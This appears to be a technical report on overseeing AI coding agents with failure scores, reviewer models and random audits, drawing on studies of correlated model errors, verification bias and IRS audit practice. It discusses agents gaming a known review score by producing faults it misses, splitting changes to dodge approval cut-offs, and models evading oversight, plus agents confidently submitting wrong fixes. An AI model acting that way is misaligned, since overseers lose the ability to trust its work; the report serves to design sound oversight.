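GPT-5 submitted a fix in every run, so a team that only monitored whether runs finished would have seen no failures. Comparing the five runs might not have helped, because Mehta found that the wrong fixes for a task resembled one another. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Mehta compared the wrong fixes with fixes for unrelated tasks, and two fixes for the same bug will often look alike whether or not they work. Mehta also treats submitting a fix as a sign of confidence, which isn't the same as the agent saying it is sure.

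Teams usually discover confident errors when a test fails or a user reports a problem in work that looked safe on every signal. A team that finds one should assume there are others like it and search for them in the work it has already accepted.

### Errors that the checker shares with the agent

Many error predictors and automated reviewers are language models. If one misunderstands a task in the same way as the agent, it will rate the agent's wrong answer as right. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of faults. If they miss faults independently, 9% get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 30% do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an agent and a reviewer from the same model family are closer to missing the same faults than to missing them independently.

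*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing randomly among the wrong answers would give 33%, but that is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

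Accurate models also agree often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure that corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% and both be wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. If they agree on 91% instead, their similarity is the excess agreement divided by the largest possible excess, which is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for which wrong answers the models prefer. By this measure, mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

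Goel and colleagues also found that models used as judges favor models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged a much smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions with known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%. All these models are now old.

Polling more models doesn't necessarily catch these errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option. Shared errors only partly explain the vote's lower score, because it also included weaker models.

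Failures that look different can have the same cause. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes 34 partly correct programs for one problem, with 16 different patterns of failure. Most failed because they relied on overall properties of a grid, such as its size, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged.

A second model can still help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A lightweight model from another company was no better than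 Opus. Song lacks the original output of the same-model reviews, so nobody can verify those records.

In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models from three companies missed different planted defects but together found them all. Planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones, as they were in the tests of step location.

If a reviewer model approves the agent's work more often than the work passes tests, the reviewer and the agent may be making the same errors. The team should then try a capable reviewer model from another company and, wherever possible, use checks that don't depend on a model's judgment.

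### New kinds of task and new models

A score can also rank work as safe because its training data contain no failures of that kind. Suppose a team's agents have mostly fixed bugs and now start to change the structure of its databases. These changes are often only a few lines long, so a score that rates longer changes as riskier will rank them as low risk. The team may first notice the problem when it gets several reports of damage from the new type of work, while the score still does as well as before on everything else. The team should check all work of the new type until it has a record of how that work turns out.

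A new model can have blind spots that the old one didn't. On 16 of the 50 tasks in Mehta's data, only one of the four models produced five wrong fixes. But the overlaps Mehta reports imply that on at least ten of those 16, that model was Llama 4, the weakest. GPT-5 produced five wrong fixes on 19 tasks, and Llama 4 did the same on all but about two of them. The old model's record may therefore be a good guide to where a stronger one will repeatedly fail.

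That evidence is limited because Llama 4 failed so often that the two lists would have shared 12 or 13 tasks by chance. A stronger model may also show fewer signs of a bad run, so a team that upgrades should look for faults in work that its monitor rated as safe.

### Groups hidden by a good average

A low average error rate in unread work can hide a group of cases with a very high one. Suppose 50 of the team's 1,000 changes are to an old billing module, and 20 of those are faulty. The score flags only five of the 50, one of which is faulty.

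| Unread changes | Number | Faulty | Fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing module | 45 | 19 | 42% |
| Everything else | 755 | 21 | 3% |
| All | 800 | 40 | 5% |

The score has halved the overall fault rate in unread work, but the rate in the billing module has risen from 40% to 42%.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in classifiers that abstain on their least confident cases. One task was to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to rely on the tube as a sign of fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

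When classifiers skipped the cases they were least confident about, average accuracy improved in all five datasets, but accuracy for the weakest group improved less than for the others or fell. In a task about the relationship between two sentences, skipping the less confident half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the weakest group and from 77% to 95% for the next weakest. In a task about hair color in photographs, accuracy for the weakest group fell as the classifier skipped more cases, because its confident answers for that group were more likely to be wrong.

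Jones and colleagues chose datasets where classifiers were known to rely on misleading clues, so their results show that the problem can be serious but not how common it is. As a remedy, they tested training the classifier to do about equally well on every group. Letting it abstain on doubtful cases then improved accuracy for all groups, but this training requires group labels.

A team that can't retrain its agent can calculate a separate fault rate for each module, programming language or type of customer. It can then lower the threshold for any group where too many faults get through. This works only for groups that somebody has thought to define, and a group with only 50 changes a week takes a while to measure.

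### Omissions and misread instructions

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a customer's data from the database and the backups, and the agent deletes it only from the database. Every line it wrote is correct, so scoring individual lines will not reveal the error. A reviewer who reads only the code cannot find it either. As *The Specification as Quality Gate* puts it, a reviewer without a specification "checks the code against itself, not against intent".

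A narrow instruction may cause omissions. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) reports that models given a specific task leave out safety-critical signals they would otherwise mention. Users usually discover an omission much later, when they need the missing part.

Comparing several runs can reveal a missing step. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) had twelve models handle simulated aircraft emergencies. For ten of them, more than half of the required steps missing from a failed run appeared in another run of the same task by the same model.

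Repetition is less useful if the agent misreads the instruction every time, as Mehta's results suggest it sometimes does. Mehta also gave agents reports of bugs that were already fixed. Each of the four models edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of runs instead of reporting that there was nothing to fix.

Making agents state their understanding of the bug before editing barely changed their success rates. Making GPT-5 write a failing test first reduced the number of tasks with five wrong fixes from 19 to 16, but did not improve its overall success rate. An agent that has misread an instruction can easily write a test for the wrong behavior.

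There is only weak direct evidence that showing reviewers the original request helps them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. In Song's experiment, two of the three outside models did slightly better without the requirements, though Song didn't test whether the differences were more than chance. It is safer for the person requesting the work to write acceptance tests before the agent starts, since those tests can fail even when the code looks fine.

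### Sound pieces that don't fit together

Some faults appear only when two changes are combined. Suppose one agent changes a function to return prices in cents instead of dollars and updates every page that uses it. On the same day, another agent writes a new invoice page that treats the function's prices as dollars. Each change works on its own, but together they bill customers 100 times the correct price.

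A score that rates one change at a time can't represent the risk that two changes cause an error together. If both changes look ordinary, a team that reads 200 of 1,000 changes has only about a 4% chance of reading both, and even then different people may read them.

Some faults appear only when two changes are combined. Studies of failure scores rate runs, steps or changes separately, so they don't measure how common these faults are. One clear sign of such a fault is that the failure disappears when the team undoes either change. The main remedy is to test the combined code before release. The team can also flag pairs of recent changes that involve the same function or data, even if both have low scores.

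### Rare, severe errors

Suppose a team's log contains 500 past faults, two of which deleted customer data. A score trained to predict faults will be fitted almost entirely to the other 498. Even if it rated both deletions as less likely to be faults than every sound change, its AUROC would fall by at most 0.004, so the usual tests would not reveal the problem.

Random checks aren't much better at finding such errors. In Attenberg and colleagues' example, one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and the system correctly classifies 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. A reviewer would have to inspect about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that the system had passed as harmless, and would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged.

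As with any very large loss, the best remedy is to check all work that could cause it, whatever its score. A team can also pay people to try to cause a particular disaster. The instructions need to be specific. When Attenberg and colleagues first asked for any page that fooled the system, people mostly submitted harmless pages that the system wrongly flagged, which were easier to find.

### Whether AI errors have a pattern

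Targeted checking assumes that errors follow a pattern. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that AI errors largely don't. People make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge, and someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong and admit to not knowing much calculus. AI errors, they say, occur at seemingly random times, don't cluster by topic, and are stated as confidently as correct answers.

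The claim about clustering doesn't fit the results for agents. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), a coding agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each. It solved 77 of them every time and never solved 28, which account for almost 60% of its failed runs.

Repeated failure doesn't prove that the agent has a fixed misconception. *MortarBench* (2026) gave models two versions of each question about mortgage applications. An error on the first version made an error on the second 3 to 10.7 times as likely, and the paper concludes from this that most errors come from false beliefs. But random guessing on hard questions can produce the same pattern. If a fifth of the questions are hard, and a model guesses wrong on half of those but misses only 1% of the easy ones, an error on the first version makes an error on the second about 7 times as likely.

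Identical wrong answers are better evidence of systematic error. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) had six vision models follow tangled paths in an image and report a sequence of eight colors. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model, which would almost never happen by chance.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, provide the best evidence for erratic errors. They split a model's error into a consistent part and a part that varies between attempts:

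error = bias² + variance

If an agent's code passes a test in seven of ten attempts, the error is 0.3. The bias is the gap between the average result and a perfect one, which is also 0.3, so bias² is 0.09. The remaining 0.21 is variance, so 70% of the error is erratic.

In the models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, the erratic share of errors was larger on tasks that took more reasoning or more actions. It was also larger in longer attempts at the same task, although these were about as successful as shorter ones. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest, but the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

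The erratic share can be misleading. For a single test, it always equals the pass rate, so an agent that passes 98% of the time has an erratic share of 98%. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes the related objection that the share can be very high when both parts of the error are tiny. A rising share may therefore mean only that a model has fixed most of its consistent errors.

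Schneier and Sanders are therefore mostly wrong about clustering, but right that AI errors can be hard for people to anticipate, as Carlini's challenge showed. They also overstate their claim about confidence, since stated confidence predicts errors somewhat better than chance. They suggest asking a model the same question repeatedly in slightly different ways, but a record of past failures is more useful for finding consistent errors.

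### What reviewers overlook in marked work

Marking the doubtful lines of a change may lead reviewers to neglect the rest. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for highlighting doubtful passages, warns that readers may assume somebody has checked the unmarked text.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review short programs containing planted problems. Reviewers who started with a review by GPT-4 found a median of 50% of the problems, the same as those who started without one. GPT-4's reviews had already listed 42% on average, so the reviewers who were given them added little. If they had found half of the problems GPT-4 missed, they would have reached about 71%. They mostly commented on the lines GPT-4 had mentioned, and they took no less time than the other reviewers.

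Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the automated review only after they have written their own. This should keep it from steering their attention, though it won't save time.

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested highlights on AI-written code with 30 programmers. The experiment provides no clear evidence that highlights made people less careful with unmarked code. In one version, the highlights marked the tokens that other programmers had most often changed. Participants kept 87.1% of the unmarked tokens. By the paper's other figures, people who saw no highlights kept about 87% of the tokens that would have been unmarked. They kept only 79.3% of all tokens, but that figure includes the tokens most in need of editing, so it isn't comparable with the 87.1%.

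Reviewers may look at a fault and still not report it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* cites a 2001 eye-tracking study of *satisfaction of search*, in which finding one injury makes a radiologist more likely to miss another. The radiologists had often looked directly at the injuries they missed. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), another eye-tracking study, developers spent longer on code labeled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly. A warning label may therefore make a review take longer without helping reviewers find more faults.

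### Comparing the two at equal effort

Reviewers who read without a score also miss many errors. In Tufano and colleagues' study, unaided reviewers overlooked half of the planted problems in programs of at most 528 lines, and took a median of 37 minutes each. Targeted checks should therefore be compared with what the same reviewers would find in the same time without a score.

Suppose 20 of the team's 100 weekly faults are of kinds that the score ranks as safe, so only one of those 20 is among the 200 changes selected for review. Reviewers again catch 70% of the faults they read.

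| How the team picks its 200 changes | Caught of the 80 other faults | Caught of the 20 blind-spot faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.2 | 2.8 | 14 |
| By the failure score | 41.3 | 0.7 | 42 |

With the score, the team catches about two fewer blind-spot faults a week than it would by reading at random, but 30 more ordinary ones. Random reading would prevent more harm only if a blind-spot fault did more than 14 times as much damage as an ordinary one, which is plausible for faults that delete customer data.

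Reviewers would also have to be very inattentive to cancel the benefit of using the score. They see 60 faulty changes when the score selects what they read and 20 when selection is random, so they would catch more faults with the score as long as they noticed at least 24% of the faulty changes they read.

Both calculations depend on how many faults the score ranks as safe and how much harm those faults do. The team can't learn either from the 42 faults it catches, because nearly all are kinds the score already ranks as risky.

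## Why some checks should be random

A team that reads only the changes its error predictor flags will find faults only in those changes. If it retrains the predictor on those results, the predictor learns to treat all other changes as safe. Reading a random sample of the unflagged changes corrects this and lets the team estimate how many faults it misses.

### How a score confirms itself

Suppose a team has 100 changes to configuration files each week, and ten are faulty. The score ranks most of the 100 as safe, so reviewers read only five. If those five are typical and reviewers catch 70% of the faults they read, they will find a faulty configuration change about once every three weeks. A log that counts every unread change as sound will then show a fault rate of about 0.35% instead of 10%. A predictor trained on this log will rank configuration changes as even safer, reviewers will stop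 reading them, and the recorded fault rate will fall to zero.

The team can leave unread changes out of the training data instead of counting them as sound. But the predictor then has very few configuration changes to learn from, and none once reviewers stop reading them. Bug reports reveal some of the missed faults, but they arrive late and often identify the wrong change.

### Verification bias in medicine

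Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate screening tests. Patients who test positive usually get a definitive examination, such as a biopsy, while most of those who test negative don't. The resulting distortion is called *verification bias*, and Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) explains the correction with a hypothetical cancer scan.

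| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Of the 55 patients with a confirmed cancer, 50 had an abnormal scan, so the scan seems to detect 91% of cancers. But only one in ten patients with a normal scan had a biopsy, so the five cancers found in that group represent about 50. With this correction, the estimated detection rate falls to 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

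The corrected figure depends heavily on a few patients. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the figure would be 77%, and if they had found none, 100%. In a published study of a cervical cancer test, the corrected detection rate was 100%, but Cronin and Vickers calculate that one missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

Researchers often overlook this bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had unrecognized verification bias.

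### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes a related difficulty with bail decisions. If a judge jails a defendant, the court never learns whether that defendant would have returned. The judge may also have based the decision on something noticed in the courtroom that isn't in the file. Released defendants may therefore be more reliable than jailed defendants whose files look the same, and a correction based on the files would miss the difference.

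If reviewers choose which unflagged code changes to open, the fault rate in those changes is a poor estimate of the rate in the rest. A reviewer might open a change because a colleague mentioned having trouble with it, and the log doesn't record that reason.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when the records include everything relevant. For example, if nobody ever checks a certain kind of case, there are no results of that kind to scale up.

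*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates under two assumptions. Among cases with the same recorded information, the chance of seeing an outcome must not depend on the outcome itself, and every kind of case must have some chance of having its outcome seen. Choosing which unflagged changes to check by lottery satisfies both assumptions by design.

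### Forty changes chosen by lottery

The team with 1,000 changes and time to read 200 could read the 160 with the highest scores, plus 40 drawn at random from the other 840. Each of the 40 represents 21 changes, so if reviewers find two faults in the 40, they would probably have found about 42 by reading all 840. If reviewers catch 70% of the faults in the changes they read, the 840 contain about 60 faults.

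That estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for two faults in 40 changes runs from 0.6% to 17%, or from about 5 to 142 faults in the 840. After allowing for the faults that reviewers overlook, the range is about 7 to 200.

Even this rough estimate can prevent a large overestimate of the share of faults the score flags. Suppose reviewers also find 36 faults in the 160 flagged changes. The two faults in the random sample represent an estimated 42, so the score flagged about 36 of 78 faults, or 46%. Counting only the 38 known faults would give 36 of 38, or 95%. Begg and Greenes applied the same correction to medical tests.

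The estimate improves as results accumulate. If reviewers find two faults in the random sample every week for ten weeks, they will have found 20 in 400 changes. The interval then narrows to between 3.1% and 7.6%, or about 26 to 64 detectable faults a week, provided the work and the agent haven't changed much over that time.

Checking a random sample also reduces the number of faults the team catches. Suppose eight of the 40 changes that the sample displaces from review are faulty. Reviewers would have caught five or six of those faults, but they will catch only one or two in an average random sample. The team therefore catches about 38 faults a week instead of 42.

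A program should draw the sample, and reviewers should not replace a dull change with a more interesting one. It is also better not to tell them which changes were picked at random, since they may read a change less carefully if they know it was scored as safe.

### When the random sample is clean

If reviewers find no faults in a random sample of *n* changes, the team can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below roughly 3/*n*. This is called the *rule of three*. If the true fault rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* changes are sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, this is close to e^(−*np*), which is 5% when *np* is about 3.

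For 300 clean readings, this gives the limit of about 1% mentioned earlier, which doesn't account for faults that reviewers overlook. At 40 random readings a week, reaching 300 takes seven or eight weeks.

A single clean week is therefore weak evidence. With 40 readings, the limit is 7.5%, or 63 faults in the 840 unflagged changes. Allowing for overlooked faults raises the limit to 90, nearly as many faults as the team's agents produce in a week.

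### Reading doubtful changes more often

Random checks don't have to give every change the same chance of being read. Suppose the team reads one in eight of the 240 more doubtful unflagged changes, and one in 60 of the 600 safest. That is still 40 readings, but each fault found in the first group now counts as eight, and each fault found in the second counts as 60. Weighting results in inverse proportion to their chance of being read is called *inverse-probability weighting*.

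Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine these weights with a model's predictions. Applied to code changes, their estimate of the overall fault rate is:

estimate = (1/*n*) Σ [*f* + (*Y* − *f*) × *ξ*/*π*]

Here *n* is the number of changes, *f* is the predicted chance that a change is faulty, and *π* is the chance that the team reads it. The variable *ξ* is 1 if the team reads the change and 0 if not, and *Y* is 1 if the change is faulty and 0 if it is sound. The formula uses the prediction for every change, then corrects it using the changes that the team read.

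For example, suppose the predictor gives each change in a group a 5% chance of being faulty, but 10% of them are faulty. The team has a 4% chance of reading each change.

| What happens to a change | How often | What it adds to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | 96% | 0.05 |
| Reviewers read it and it is sound | 3.6% | 0.05 − 0.05 × 25 = −1.2 |
| Reviewers read it and it is faulty | 0.4% | 0.05 + 0.95 × 25 = 23.8 |

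The average contribution is 0.048 − 0.043 + 0.095 = 0.10, the true rate. The estimate is therefore *unbiased*, meaning right on average, even though the prediction was wrong by half. This works for any prediction, as long as every change has some chance of being read and the team knows that chance.

The choice of *π* affects how much the estimate varies. Zrnic and Candès make it proportional to the model's uncertainty, which for a yes-or-no outcome is twice the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the predicted chance of a fault. A change with a 5% chance of a fault is then five times as likely to be read as one with a 1% chance. In their experiments, which included opinion polls and protein data, the method in some cases needed at least 80% fewer labels than a classical estimate.

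This rule is for measuring the fault rate, so it treats a change that is 95% likely to be faulty the same as one that is 5% likely to be. A team that also wants to catch faults should read the changes that are likely to be faulty anyway.

This method is weakest when the predictor is confident and wrong. If it wrongly rates a group of changes as almost certainly sound, the team might read only one in 500 of them. In most weeks the team would find no faults there and its estimate of total faults would be too low, but finding a single fault would add 500 to the estimate. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can make the estimates very noisy. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses this by learning a smoother rule for choosing what to label. A simpler precaution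 is to give every change a minimum chance of being read, such as one in 60.

The weights also help in retraining the predictor. In the simple lottery, each of the 160 flagged changes counts once and each of the 40 random ones counts 21 times, which adds up to 1,000. Without the weights, flagged changes would make up 80% of the training data, though they are only 16% of the team's work.

### How the US tax authority uses random audits

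The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has combined random and targeted checks for decades. Its main score for individual tax returns, the Discriminant Function (DIF), dates from 1971. *Individual Returns With Large Business Losses and No Income* (2020), a report by the inspector general who oversees the IRS (TIGTA), explains that the agency builds the score from audits of a representative random sample of returns. The IRS then scores every return and makes the highest-scoring ones available to examiners.

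Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) note in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* that the IRS does not train its DIF score on results from targeted audits, which prevents the score's own selections from reinforcing it. The random audits are also more thorough, covering a return almost line by line, while targeted audits concentrate on particular issues.

The IRS also uses the random audits to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. Examiners miss some underreporting, so the IRS estimates what its best examiners would have found. *Tax Gap* (2024), by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that this adjustment raises estimated underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. The code example divides by 70% for the same reason. Both corrections may be too small, because even the best reviewers may miss some errors.

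Random audits are expensive, and the IRS has cut them from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 4,000 for 2021. It drew only 1,500 of the 4,000 at random from all returns and chose the other 2,500 for their high predicted risk. IRS officials told GAO that the smaller sample will make the estimate of unpaid tax less certain. According to TIGTA, they also said that difficulty maintaining the random audits could make DIF less accurate.

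Henderson and colleagues, who include IRS researchers, tested how much random auditing costs. They treated past random audits as if they covered the whole population and simulated several ways of choosing 600 returns a year to audit. The table shows the total tax each method found, the average error in its estimate of underreporting, and how much that estimate varied between trials.

| How the returns were chosen | Tax found | Average error | Variation (standard deviation) |
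|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underreporting | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| 10% random, estimate from a model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| 10% random, estimate from the random part only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% |
| Lottery favoring risky returns, with weights | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% |

Choosing 10% of the returns at random reduced the tax found by about 5%, which is within the margin of error, and cut the average error by more than half. But 60 random audits a year were too few to give a precise estimate on their own. The weighted lottery did slightly better than the separate random sample, though its estimates also varied a lot.

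In the simulation, purely targeted selection found the most tax, so the results don't show that a score always gets worse without random checks. Henderson and colleagues suggest that errors in the model's predictions and changes in the population gave the targeted method enough variety to learn from. Every method also started with two years of random audits. The researchers warn that targeted selection may not provide enough variety in a larger population.

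### Why predictable checks invite evasion

Game theorists model the choice of what to check as an *inspection game*. One player decides whether to break a rule, and the other, the inspector, decides whether to check. If the inspector always checks, the first player never breaks the rule and the checks are wasted. But if the inspector then stops checking, the first player gains by breaking the rule again. The stable solution is to check at random, just often enough that the first player gains nothing by breaking the rule.

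Suppose somebody who breaks a rule gains 100 if nobody notices and loses 900 if they are caught. They lose on average once the chance of being caught is above 100 / (100 + 900), or 10%. If a check finds 70% of violations, the inspector has to check about 14% of cases at random to reach that chance. If the inspector instead checks only cases above a known cut-off, the chance of being caught below it is zero, so even a very large penalty has no effect there.

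Developers can get around a cut-off without meaning any harm. If every change of more than 300 lines needs a person's approval, a developer in a hurry may ask an agent to split a 600-line change into three. Nobody then has to approve the code, even though it is no safer.

Random checks work even when everyone knows about them. A score works better when it is kept secret, and TIGTA says only a limited number of IRS staff have access to the details of how DIF is developed. But people can often work out roughly what a score is based on from what gets checked.

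Training an agent against a known score can lead it to make more faults that the score misses, even if the agent has no fear of being caught. Suppose the score flags 60 of an agent's 100 weekly faults, and the team trains the agent to make changes with low scores. Afterwards, the score flags only 10 faults but misses 55, up from 40. Flagged faults have fallen by 83%, but total faults have fallen by only 35%. The score now detects 15% of faults instead of 60%.

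This can happen without the agent intending it. Training reinforces whatever lowers the score, and replacing a visible fault with one the score can't detect lowers it just as well as writing correct code. Generating several versions of a change and keeping the one with the lowest score can have a similar but milder effect. A team that uses a score to train the agent or to choose between versions should use a different score to select changes for review, and should read randomly chosen changes to find out whether the agent has really improved.

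Random checks also help against a model that tries to evade oversight, because it can't predict which parts of its work will go unchecked.

### Choosing the random share

The size of the random sample should depend on how precisely and how soon the team needs to know its missed-fault rate. In the table, reviewers find a fault in one of every 24 randomly chosen changes, and, as in the earlier example, the team catches about one fewer fault for every ten changes it reads at random.

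| Random readings a week | Caught faults given up a week | 95% interval for the fault rate after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.4–9.5% |
| 20 | 2 | 2.0–7.5% |
| 40 | 4 | 2.6–6.4% |

It takes about four times the sample to halve the width of the interval. For a team with a budget of 200 readings, making 20 to 40 of them random seems a reasonable start. The team should use more when the score is new, the agent's model changes or a new type of work arrives, and can use fewer once several months of results agree.

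Small groups of changes need their own minimum sample size. If 50 of the 840 unflagged changes are to the billing module, a random sample of 40 will include only two or three of them. Reading ten billing changes a week would give a useful estimate for that module much sooner, as long as the team adjusts the weights so that the extra billing changes don't skew the overall estimate.

### When to retrain or withdraw the predictor

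A team should decide in advance which results would make it act, because it is easy to explain away a bad month afterwards. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) cites federal guidance that organizations should document how much drift in a model's behavior is acceptable, and may need to retrain the model if it drifts further.

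It makes sense to retrain the predictor if the fault rate in the random sample stays above the team's limit, after allowing for overlooked faults, or if several missed faults have something in common, for example the same module or type of change. The team should test the new predictor on random readings from later weeks that were not in its training data.

The team can decide whether to withdraw the predictor by comparing the fault rates in flagged and random changes. In the example, reviewers find faults in 23% of flagged changes and 5% of random ones, so the predictor is clearly useful. If the rates were 9% and 8%, it would be barely better than choosing changes at random, and the team should go back to random reading or a skim of everything while it builds a better predictor. If the predictor fails on only one type of work, the team can withdraw it just for that type.

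A replacement predictor may be better by one measure and worse by another. When the IRS piloted a new model for selecting returns, it expected the model to find more tax per hour of work but also to select more returns that needed no correction. According to TIGTA, the agency had not decided whether to use it. A code-review team could face a similar choice between catching more faults and preventing the most damage, so it should choose its main measure before comparing predictors.
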